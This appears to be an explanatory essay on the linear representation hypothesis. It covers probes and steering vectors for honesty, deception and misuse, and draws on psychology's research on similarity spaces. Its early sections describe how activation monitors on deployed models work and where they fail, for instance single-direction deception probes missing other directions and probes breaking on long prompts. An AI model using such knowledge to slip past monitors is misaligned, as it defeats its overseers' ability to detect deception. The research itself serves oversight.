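# Should safety-relevant concepts be expected to have linear geometry in language models?

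## What it means for a concept to be linear in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers from its input. Researchers have found that these numbers contain traces of recognisable concepts, such as the language of a text, the sex of the person it describes, and whether a statement is true. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent such high-level concepts as directions in the space of these numbers.

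Much AI safety work relies on this claim. If honesty is a direction, a developer can monitor a model by measuring how far its internal state lies along that direction and raising an alarm when the reading drops. The developer can also steer the model by pushing its state along the direction to make it more honest. Monitoring needs little extra computation because the model already computes its internal state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that read the internal state of Google's Gemini for signs of a cyberattack request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a second language model read the text. The findings informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. Wide adoption is still some way off. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) identifies accuracy as one obstacle, because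 defensive and offensive security work are hard to tell apart.

Methods that use one direction per concept work only to the extent that the model represents the concept as a single direction. If sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) covers several habits that a model stores separately, a monitor built on one direction will catch one habit and miss the rest. Training puts some pressure on models to represent concepts as directions. Models also learn from human text, and psychologists have studied for decades when human concepts behave like points and regions in a space. Neither fact establishes whether honesty, harm or sycophancy is linear, but both lead to predictions that experiments can test.

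### Activations, directions and probes

A language model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space.

A two-dimensional example shows how a direction can be used as a detector. Suppose a model's activations average (4, 5) when it answers honestly and (1, 1) when it answers dishonestly. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The honest average projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the dishonest average to 1.4, so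 the threshold can be set halfway between them, at 3.9. A new answer with activation (5, 2) scores 4.6 and is classified as honest, while one with activation (2, 3) scores 3.6 and is classified as dishonest. The points that score exactly 3.9 form a straight line at right angles to the direction. In more dimensions, they form a flat surface called a hyperplane.

A linear probe is any classifier that compares a weighted sum of activation values with a threshold. The two usual ways to find the weights are the difference of class means, described above, and logistic regression. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses the difference of class means with the same midpoint threshold. Logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability and adjusts the weights and threshold step by step until the probabilities fit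 the labels as closely as possible.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even on clean data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a geometric explanation, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to an activation and a false one subtracts it, while an unrelated feature, such as formality, adds a positive or negative multiple of (1, 1). Formality averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But this direction is a poor detector of truth because formality also changes the first entry. Weights of (1, −1) work better because they cancel the effect of formality and leave only truth. Given enough data, logistic regression learns those weights, which point 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

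Steering with (1, 0) makes the activation "truer" and changes nothing else. Steering with (1, −1) is the same as adding the truth vector twice and subtracting the formality vector once, so the output would also become less formal. In experiments on the LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, but the difference of means was more closely tied to the model's subsequent output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that a steering vector and a set of probe weights are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. For example, if the first entry of every activation is doubled, the first entry of the steering vector must also double, while the first probe weight must halve.

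Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it holds only for the kind of data it was measured on. A harder test is transfer, a probe's performance on a kind of case absent from its training. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along its exact opposite. A probe trained on the "larger" statements would label true "smaller" statements false and false ones true, however high its AUROC on the "larger" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two sets lined up. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Part of their solution was to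 replace the single weighted sum with a design that passes each activation through a small neural network and keeps the highest-scoring stretch of text.

### Three claims that share a word

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Agreement on its meaning has not kept pace. At least three claims go by the word "linear":

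1. The concept is linearly decodable: a linear probe can read it from activations on new examples.
2. The concept has a graded direction: it occupies one direction, and the projection onto that direction rises with the degree of the concept.
3. The direction steers: adding it to the model's activations changes behaviour in the way the concept would lead one to expect.

Decodability is the weakest sense in which a concept can be linear. Lee and colleagues define it for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and set of inputs. The concept is linearly decodable if some choice of weights and offset keeps the average error below a tolerance. The definition of the concept can greatly affect the result. In their example, a small model had learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for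 whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A failed probe for "dishonesty" might likewise mean that the model represents a different distinction from the one in the labels, rather than that it has no linear representation. One check is to fit a small neural network to the same activations, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* does. If the network's AUROC is much higher than the linear probe's, a single direction misses part of the signal.

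For a graded direction, the projection should also be "monotonically related" to the presence of the property (*Beyond Fixed Directions*, 2026), so that a bigger lie, for instance, never scores as more honest than a smaller one. Probes that sort examples into two classes do not test this, and their success does not show that the direction they found is the only one. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, with accuracy above 90% in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another, finding about 20 usable directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. These counts probably overstate how many parts deception has, since a new probe can pick up on wording or topic that happens to correlate with the label, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that deception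 occupies a single axis.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and that moving the activation along the circle changes the model's answers predictably. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the rest, so a probe for "Tuesday" should work well. But no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday, because the circle returns to Monday after Sunday. Because of this result, Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separated two properties that an influential earlier definition had combined. The first is that a concept is one-dimensional. The second is that it behaves linearly in the mathematical sense, growing by scaling and combining with other concepts by addition. Olah considers the second property more fundamental,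 and a circle can have it. However, a monitor with a single threshold depends on the first.

The circles also refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses is a direction. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is safe but of little use to anyone building a monitor, because it could be true whether or not honesty is a direction. The question therefore has to be asked separately for each concept.

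A direction that works for reading a concept from a model's activations can fail to steer the model's output. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how good a situation is for the person in it, in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. The direction found by logistic regression most accurately identified the better of two scenarios, so projections onto it tracked the degree of utility, but adding or subtracting it barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of class means did best across all the tests combined.

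In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the components by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. The top hundred components in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared components flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for components that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. On a held-out half of the data, the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%, so the difference is real but smaller than the first figures suggest. The probe's direction as a whole does influence the model, but the experiment is evidence against using the probe's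 weights alone to infer which parts of the direction are responsible.

Steering can also succeed when a method for reading the concept fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. It reports that these vectors steer the model without being readable through the logit lens, a method that applies the model's own output step to a middle layer. A trained probe might still read them. Even when a concept does have a direction, an experimenter may recover it imprecisely. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples also reflects whatever else varies with the concept.

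### Counterfactual pairs

The best-known attempt to tie these claims together is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, words that differ in that concept and nothing else: king and queen, man and woman. The mathematics is short. At its last step a model has one vector for the context, λ, and one for each word, γ, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). For two words the log-odds are therefore

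log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction g, then the log-odds for each pair equal λ · g times a positive number, so g works as a linear probe for every pair. Steering adds a vector s to the context vector λ. This shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by s · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is positive whenever s · g is. The odds between "king" and its French counterpart "roi" do not change if s has a zero dot product with the English-to-French direction. The probe g and the steering vector s are generally different vectors. Park and colleagues show that they coincide under a special inner product (a rule for measuring angles and lengths) in which concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. They estimate this inner product from the spread of the model's word vectors.

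"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether 27 concepts were linear in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. After the words "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the model's top prediction and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

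It is unclear how much of this applies to honesty. The algebra needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness has no such pairs. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles reported in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. That criticism weakens the evidence for the special inner product but does not affect the log-odds argument. A more serious limit is that the proofs cover only the final step before the output, whereas Lee and colleagues observe that probes and steering tend to work best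 in the middle of the network, which nobody has explained.

### Representation engineering

Safety researchers began reading and altering concepts in models' activations before the theory was developed. Zou and colleagues called this approach representation engineering and applied it to concepts including honesty, power-seeking and harmfulness. They drew on a view in cognitive neuroscience that explains thought by patterns of activity across populations of neurons, rather than by the connections between individual neurons.

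Zou and colleagues prompted the model in matched ways, for example with instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the activations within each pair and took the direction along which the differences varied most. The resulting honesty direction classified over 90% of held-out examples correctly, and adding or subtracting it could change a lie into a true answer or the reverse. They also held that, besides classifying accurately, a direction should change behaviour when strengthened, impair performance when removed, and restore it when put back.

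In one of their experiments, the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 35.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A fixed honesty vector raised the score to 42.4%, and a vector computed separately for each input, from a truthful and an untruthful version of the prompt, raised it to 54.0%. The second vector may have done better partly because it used more computation and more information about each question. The difference would also be expected if the shift towards honesty pointed in somewhat different directions for different questions.

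Researchers now apply the approach from these early papers to much stronger models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

### What psychologists measured

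Psychologists use the term "similarity space" for an arrangement of items in which more similar items are closer together. To build one, an experimenter asks people how alike the items in many pairs are, then looks for positions that put similar items near each other. This makes sense only if judged dissimilarity behaves like distance, which always obeys three rules called the metric axioms. An item is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to it than that (minimality). The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A (symmetry). The direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance by way of B (the triangle inequality). Human judgments sometimes break these rules.

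Within such a space, a concept is a region. The region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line from one side to the other crosses the hole. A concept's prototype is its most typical case, which people compare other cases against. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Two categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate them completely.

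This vocabulary is based on judgments of how similar two items are, not on probes. A probe takes a single item and tests which side of a boundary it falls on, or how far along an axis it lies. Even a complete table of distances between items would not show where the boundary is. In the two-dimensional example above, the activations (5, 2) and (2, 3) are about 3.2 apart and fall on opposite sides of the honesty threshold, while (5, 2) and (9, 9) are about 8.1 apart and fall on the same side.

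A model's predictions also don't determine the distances between its vectors. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or skew the final layer's word vectors, make a compensating change to the context vectors, and leave every prediction the same. This changes distances and angles, but flat boundaries stay flat and convex regions stay convex. Human findings about boundaries and regions should therefore bear on probes more directly than findings about how similar people judge things to be. Arguing from human similarity judgments to a sycophancy probe requires showing both that the judgments describe a space at all and that the concept's region in that space has a shape that a flat boundary can separate or a single axis can measure.

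## When human similarity behaves like distance, and what its failures imply

People's judgments of similarity behave much like distances for some stimuli, such as colours, but the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that they do not for others, such as countries. Even if language models learn these judgments from human text, the best-known violations of the rules of distance don't rule out representing the concepts as directions, because ordinary vectors can reproduce those violations. Tversky also found that people weight features differently in different contexts, which is a bigger problem for probes.

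### Where distance works

Generalization is the tendency to expect that what holds for one thing will hold for similar things. Someone who falls ill after eating a berry will avoid berries that look like it. In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization falls exponentially with distance in a psychological space, so that similarity equals exp(−distance). Similarity is then 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.05 at distance 3 and 0.02 at distance 4. The same increase in distance therefore reduces similarity much more between close neighbours than between things that are already far apart.

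*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh et al., 2023) describes how psychologists test this law. They collect similarity ratings or count how often people confuse one item with another. An algorithm then places similar items close together. Shepard's method assumes only that similarity falls with distance, so the data determine the shape of the curve relating the two.

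Shepard also gave a reason to expect an exponential curve. In his account, an animal has found one item with some property and must guess whether a second item shares it. The property belongs to everything in some region of the space, but the animal does not know the region's size. In a made-up example, the items lie on a line and the region is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units long. A 4-unit region that contains the first item also contains an item one unit away in three-quarters of its possible positions, compared with half for a 2-unit region and none for a 1-unit region. The chance that the second item shares the property is the average of these, 0.42. It falls to 0.17 at two units and 0.08 at three, so each extra unit cuts the chance by half or slightly more. Marjieh and colleagues note that many different assumptions about the regions lead to a roughly exponential curve.

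Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, point out that Shepard's version of the law covers only generalization from one stimulus to one other, where both are points in a continuous metric space. Most of the evidence also came from small sets of simple stimuli, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of items, from 190 pairs for 20 items to 19,900 for 200. Marjieh and colleagues report that the law holds for naturalistic stimuli too.

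An exponential generalization curve does not prove that the mind stores points in a space. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* obtains an approximately exponential curve from a network that represents each stimulus by its features and by pairs of features. The curve's shape comes from how many of these elements two stimuli share. A stimulus with four features has ten elements, four single features and six pairs. A second stimulus shares six of the ten if it differs in one feature, three if it differs in two, and only one if it differs in three.

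How differences along two dimensions combine into one distance depends on whether the dimensions are integral or separable. People perceive integral dimensions, such as the hue and brightness of a colour, as a single whole. With separable dimensions, such as size and shape, they can easily attend to one and ignore the other. *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions* describes the usual finding that integral dimensions combine by the Euclidean rule, which measures straight-line distance, and separable ones by the city-block rule, which adds the differences on each dimension. If two items differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other, they are 5 apart by the Euclidean rule and 7 by the city-block rule. In *Concept Generalization in Separable and Integral Stimulus Spaces*, Davidenko and Tenenbaum describe the resulting patterns of generalization from one example as circles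 for integral dimensions and diamonds for separable ones.

Similarity judgments about the same physical dimensions can follow either rule. Hyman and Well, in *Perceptual Separability and Spatial Models*, asked people to compare single patches of colour, and the Euclidean rule fitted their judgments. They then made cards with two separate parts, each varying on only one of the two colour dimensions. The city-block rule seemed to fit judgments of these cards better.

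The difference matters for directions because a Euclidean space has no preferred axes. If we rotate the axes until the two items above differ on only one of them, the Euclidean distance stays at 5 but the city-block distance falls from 7 to 5. So only city-block judgments can reveal which axes people use. Jones and Goldstone, in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, go further, questioning whether right angles have any psychological meaning for dimensions like those of colour.

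Neither rule settles whether a concept is linear in a model. Brightness could lie along a direction in a space of either kind. No single direction puts hues in order, because they form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. The same is true of the days of the week in the models that Engels and colleagues studied. Distances between points on a circle satisfy every metric axiom, so similarities can behave like distances even when a concept has no graded direction.

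### Tversky's challenge

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, accepted that dimensions suit colours and tones. He doubted that they suit faces, countries or personalities, which he thought people compare by matching features. His alternative, the contrast model, gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a,b) = θ f(A∩B) − α f(A−B) − β f(B−A).

Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features unique to a or b lower it.

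The model allows similarity to depend on the order of comparison. In "a toy train is like a real train", the toy train is the subject and the real train is what Tversky called the referent. He proposed that people concentrate on the subject, so α is larger than β. A toy train has few features that a real train lacks, but a real train has many that a toy lacks, so "a real train is like a toy train" seems less apt. More generally, a less prominent thing should seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Distance cannot depend on order because of the symmetry axiom.

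To test this, Tversky used 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent, such as China and North Korea. He asked 69 people to choose between the two possible wordings for each pair. For every pair, most people chose the wording that made the prominent country the referent; 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China". Two other groups of 77 people rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher when the prominent country was the referent (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01), but the difference was small, averaging 0.42 points according to Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* (1978).

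Ratings might reflect habits of speech rather than similarity, so Tversky also examined confusions between letters. He and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters, each for about a thousandth of a second, and asked whether the two were the same. In each block of trials, one letter was a standard the person knew in advance. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. Because people answered only "same" or "different", a preference for naming certain letters cannot explain the gap. Tversky found a similar pattern in older Morse code data from 598 people. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, people answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first. In 181, they did so more often when the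 longer signal came first.

Tversky had less evidence against the other two axioms. Minimality requires everything to be equally similar to itself, but people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as identical more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, they mistake an item for a different one more often than they identify it correctly.

Tversky offered an example against the triangle inequality, based on one from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The direct distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems longer than the route through Cuba. He cautioned that such examples "do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality", because ratings don't have a fixed zero. Suppose people rate the dissimilarities as 2 for Jamaica and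 Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. These ratings break the rule because 2 + 3 is less than 9. But if the scale's true zero is 4 points lower, each rating rises by 4, and the rule holds because 6 + 7 equals 13.

A stronger test needs an ordering of dissimilarities that no distance could produce. Suppose squares vary in size and shade. One route from a small, light square to a large, dark one passes through a square of medium size and shade, and another passes through a large, light square. If the medium square lies on the straight line between the two ends, the first route cannot be longer than the second. Each step on the first route changes both size and shade a little, while each step on the second changes only one of them, but by more. People would violate the constraint if they judged each step on the first route to be larger than either step on the second. *Similarity,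 Separability, and the Triangle Inequality* (Tversky and Gati, 1982) developed an ordinal test from this principle and reported violations for stimuli with separable dimensions. A violation shows that at least one of the triangle inequality and the straight-line assumption is false.

### Replies and replications

Geometric models can accommodate asymmetry by keeping distance symmetric and adding one number per item. In 1978, Carol Krumhansl proposed that dissimilarity depends on the distance between two items and on how crowded the space is around each. If d is the distance and δ is the density around an item, the dissimilarity of a to b is d(a,b) + αδ(a) + βδ(b). The weights α and β are separate from Tversky's. Suppose two items are 3 apart, with densities of 2 and 1, and only the density around the subject, a, counts (α = 1, β = 0). The dissimilarity is 5 when the item in the denser region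 is the subject and 4 when the other item is.

In a related proposal, Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many apparent asymmetries in similarity are really biases attached to individual items, which may arise because some items are easier to perceive or remember. In the simplest version, a judgment is the sum of a symmetric similarity, a bias for the subject, and a bias for the referent. Tversky's letter experiment does not rule out such biases, because they belong to the stimulus rather than to the choice of response.

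The asymmetry in ratings has also been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of Comparison*, asked 84 students to rate the similarity of pairs of countries and animals on a nine-point scale. Ratings of the country pairs averaged 5.48 with the prominent country as referent and 5.39 with it as subject, and the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both orders. Neither set showed a reliable asymmetry. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 varied pairs, also found none. Prominence was hard to measure too, because the item that people called more prominent was often not the one they preferred as referent. In Tversky's data, the two measures had agreed almost perfectly.

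Aguilar and Medin found the effect only when each person rated both orders of a pair, one immediately after the other. The average ratings were 4.22 and 3.97, in the direction Tversky predicted. Seeing both orders together may draw attention to a difference that people otherwise ignore, or suggest that the experimenter expects one. When Aguilar and Medin repeated another team's successful experiment with the same materials, the difference shrank to less than a tenth of a point and was no longer reliable.

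Some asymmetries remain despite these failures. In the second experiment, students who listed features gave more distinctive ones for the subject than for the referent, as Tversky's theory predicts, even though their ratings did not shift. The letter and Morse code results don't depend on ratings. Still, symmetry is a good approximation for most judgments, as Tversky and Gati themselves said. They compared a similarity space to a flat map, which surveyors can use over short distances although the earth is round.

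The triangle inequality received a direct test on similarity ratings in Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The Triangle Inequality Constraint in Similarity Judgments*. They combined the inequality with Shepard's law. If similarity is exp(−distance), then adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the rule becomes

Sim(A,C) ≥ Sim(A,B) × Sim(B,C).

If Jamaica and Cuba have a similarity of 0.75, and so do Cuba and Russia, then Jamaica and Russia must have a similarity of at least 0.56.

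They collected ratings from 431 people and kept 388 after removing those who used the scale oddly. About half rated 19 triplets of countries, and the rest rated 21 triplets of other items, such as razor, knife and fork. Random ratings would break the rule 25% of the time, so they counted a triplet as a violation only if significantly more than 25% of people broke the rule. Four of the 19 country triplets and 10 of the 21 others met this criterion. The rule was broken by 41.4% of people for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, and by 59.4% for razor, knife and fork.

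The evidence for countries is fragile. When Yearsley and colleagues excluded ratings that made a violation impossible, only 3 of the 19 country triplets passed, which they could not distinguish from chance. The result for the other items held up, with 14 of 21 triplets passing. The rule also depends on how similarity is assumed to relate to distance. If similarity follows a Gaussian curve, exp(−distance²), as some researchers assume, the lower limit in the example above falls from 0.56 to 0.32. A similarity of 0.4 would then satisfy the rule, though it breaks the original version. Since Yearsley and colleagues chose triplets they expected to violate the rule, their experiment shows that violations occur but not how common they are.

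Yearsley and colleagues also criticise the available explanations. Krumhansl suggested that people compare items within a subspace, such as communism for Cuba and Russia, but her model does not predict which subspace they choose. Nosofsky's model of categorisation can produce violations if attention shifts between dimensions, and the contrast model can produce them if its weights change. Without an independent way to predict those changes, researchers can only fit either explanation after the fact.

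### Ordinary vectors can break the rules

Tversky's contrast model, which he presented as an alternative to geometry, can be translated exactly into vectors if features are either present or absent and their weights are additive. The derivation below starts from his formula, but he did not report this result.

Give each feature its own entry in a vector. If a thing has the feature, set the entry to the square root of the feature's weight, and otherwise set it to zero. The dot product ⟨a,b⟩, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is then the total weight of the shared features, f(A∩B). The squared length |a|² is the total weight of all the features of a. The features that only a has therefore weigh |a|² − ⟨a,b⟩, and those that only b has weigh |b|² − ⟨a,b⟩. Substituting these into the contrast model gives

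S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)⟨a,b⟩ − α|a|² − β|b|².

Suppose a has 3 features, b has 5, they share 2, and every feature has weight 1. Let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then S(a,b) = 2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, and S(b,a) = 2 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6. The dot product is the same in both orders, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the lengths of the vectors. The difference S(a,b) − S(b,a) always equals (α − β)(|b|² − |a|²), which here is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

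This is a symmetric similarity plus a separate number for each item, the same form as Nosofsky's bias account. Under these assumptions, the two theories allow the same patterns but explain the numbers differently. Both also predict that asymmetries add across pairs. If reversing the order changes the rating by 1 point for Luxembourg and Belgium and by 2 points for Belgium and France, it should change the rating by 3 points for Luxembourg and France. If it didn't, that would count against both theories.

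The features in this construction are directions. A probe for "communist" would compare the relevant entry with a threshold. It would work perfectly however asymmetric the similarity judgments were, because it never compares two items in both orders. The features also don't have to line up with individual entries of an activation. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product and length unchanged, so a model could store the features along any set of perpendicular directions.

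The Jamaica example casts doubt on similarity as distance, but vectors can reproduce it too, with one direction for each of its two concepts. Let the first entry stand for being in the Caribbean and the second for being communist, so that Jamaica is (1, 0), Cuba is (1, 1) and Russia is (0, 1). Cuba is at a distance of 1 from each of the others, and Jamaica and Russia are about 1.4 apart, so the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. But suppose similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cuba is at 45 degrees to each of the others, so its similarity to each is 0.5. Jamaica and Russia are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Since 0.5 × 0.5 is more than 0, these similarities break the multiplicative rule. Yearsley and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, using a model of similarity based on the mathematics of quantum theory.

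The translation is exact only if the weights of separate features add. If two features together count for more than the sum of their weights, the vector needs another entry for the combination. If a model has not computed that combination, no single direction can represent a concept that depends on it. This is a reason to doubt that some concepts are linear, but it is unrelated to asymmetry.

### Tests on vector models

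In *Modelling Metric Violations in (Geometric) Conceptual Spaces*, Kaushik and Thompson (2024) tried to get human-like violations from language model vectors by representing each country as a cloud of points instead of a single point. They asked ChatGPT for 50 phrases about each country and converted each phrase into a vector with BERT, an earlier language model. To measure the distance from one country to another, they found the distance from each phrase in the first country's cloud to the nearest phrase in the second's, and took the largest of these distances.

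The measure is asymmetric even though the distance between any two phrases is symmetric. Suppose one country's phrases lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and another's single phrase lies at 0. The distance from the first country to the second is 10, because the phrase at 10 has no close match, but the distance from the second to the first is 0. A country with more varied features therefore seems less similar to a simpler one than the simpler one seems to it, much as in Tversky's account of prominence.

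Kaushik and Thompson compared their measure with ratings from 198 people. It predicted the direction and size of asymmetries better than a rival method based on dot products between single vectors, though the result depended on the prompt. Phrases listing only good things about a country predicted asymmetry best, while more balanced descriptions predicted overall similarity better. The improvement was slight for the triangle inequality, where the measure's predictions correlated with human results at 0.446, compared with 0.433 for the rival method and 0.351 for plain word vectors. The paper also states the condition for a violation backwards, so its correlations are more informative than its count of violations. The asymmetry came from comparing BERT's existing vectors in a new way.

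*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) builds the contrast model into the network. An ordinary output layer scores each possible answer by its dot product with the network's internal vector. They replaced this score with Tversky's formula. In their version, a vector has a feature if its dot product with a learned feature vector is positive, and the size of the dot product is the strength of the feature, so each feature is a direction with a threshold at zero. The threshold lets one layer compute functions that no linear layer can, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

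Tversky layers helped most in small models trained from scratch. Doumbouya and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For GPT-2 trained only on the Penn Treebank, a small text collection, Tversky layers lowered perplexity from 136.0 to 125.9 with 34.8% fewer parameters when input and output shared the same word vectors, and from 134.1 to 117.6 with 28.5% fewer when they did not. The best perplexity, 19.99, came from an ordinary GPT-2 that started from its pretrained weights and shared its word vectors. The Tversky version reached 20.46, but its new parameters had the disadvantage of starting at random. In image recognition, a Tversky layer on top of a frozen network raised accuracy on bird species from 36.0% to 44.9%, but when the whole network could adapt, the two versions were almost equal, at 83.7% and 83.6%. Ordinary layers seem able to make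 up the difference with enough training.

The trained networks also learned a larger α than β, in line with Tversky's claim that people focus on the subject of a comparison. This shows that asymmetric comparison can be useful to a network, but not that ordinary models perform worse without it or that their concepts are not directions.

Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Analogy*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about analogies in word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. These models represent the relation between two words as the difference between their vectors, so "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds if the two differences are similar. This approach predicted human ratings well for some relations, such as a worker and a tool, and poorly for others. The cosine between differences failed completely for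 words with similar meanings and for opposites.

Human judgments of analogies also violated symmetry. Chen and colleagues presented 500 comparisons in both orders, and the order made a significant difference in 77 of them, compared with about 25 expected by chance. People gave "angry is to smile as exhausted is to run" an average of 4.76 out of 7, but only 2.36 with the pairs reversed. A reader who sees "angry" and "smile" first might think that anger puts people off smiling, much as exhaustion puts them off running. A reader who sees "exhausted" and "run" first would naturally think that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry.

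Chen and colleagues tested the triangle inequality on twelve sets of three word pairs. In one set, "nurse and patient" matches "mother and baby" because one cares for the other, and "mother and baby" matches "frog and tadpole" because one is the parent of the other. Across all the sets, people rated these two good analogies at 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the analogy between the first and third pairs at 2.99. The three analogies did not differ significantly in word2vec or GloVe. Chen and colleagues concluded that better embeddings could not overcome such violations of the triangle inequality.

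That conclusion holds for models that give each relation one fixed vector and compare relations with a symmetric measure of distance, but it does not extend to directions in general. Like Cuba in Tversky's example, "mother and baby" shares a different feature with each of its neighbours, and two directions can represent that. The symmetry result is harder to explain with a fixed number for each item. The first pair seems to determine which relation people look for, so the features that matter change with the order. A contextual language model could allow for this, because the activations for the second pair depend on the first, though a probe with fixed weights could still have trouble.

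### When context changes the weights

Tversky found that the salience of a feature depends partly on the other items being considered. The feature "real" doesn't help sort actual animals, but it does once the set includes mermaids and centaurs. He called a feature diagnostic if it helps classify the items in the set, and predicted that people would give diagnostic features more weight.

In one test, Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that Norway makes people group the Nordic countries together, which leaves Austria with Hungary. In a separate sorting task with the same countries, 60% of people paired Austria with Sweden when the set included Poland, while 96% paired it with Hungary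 when the set included Norway.

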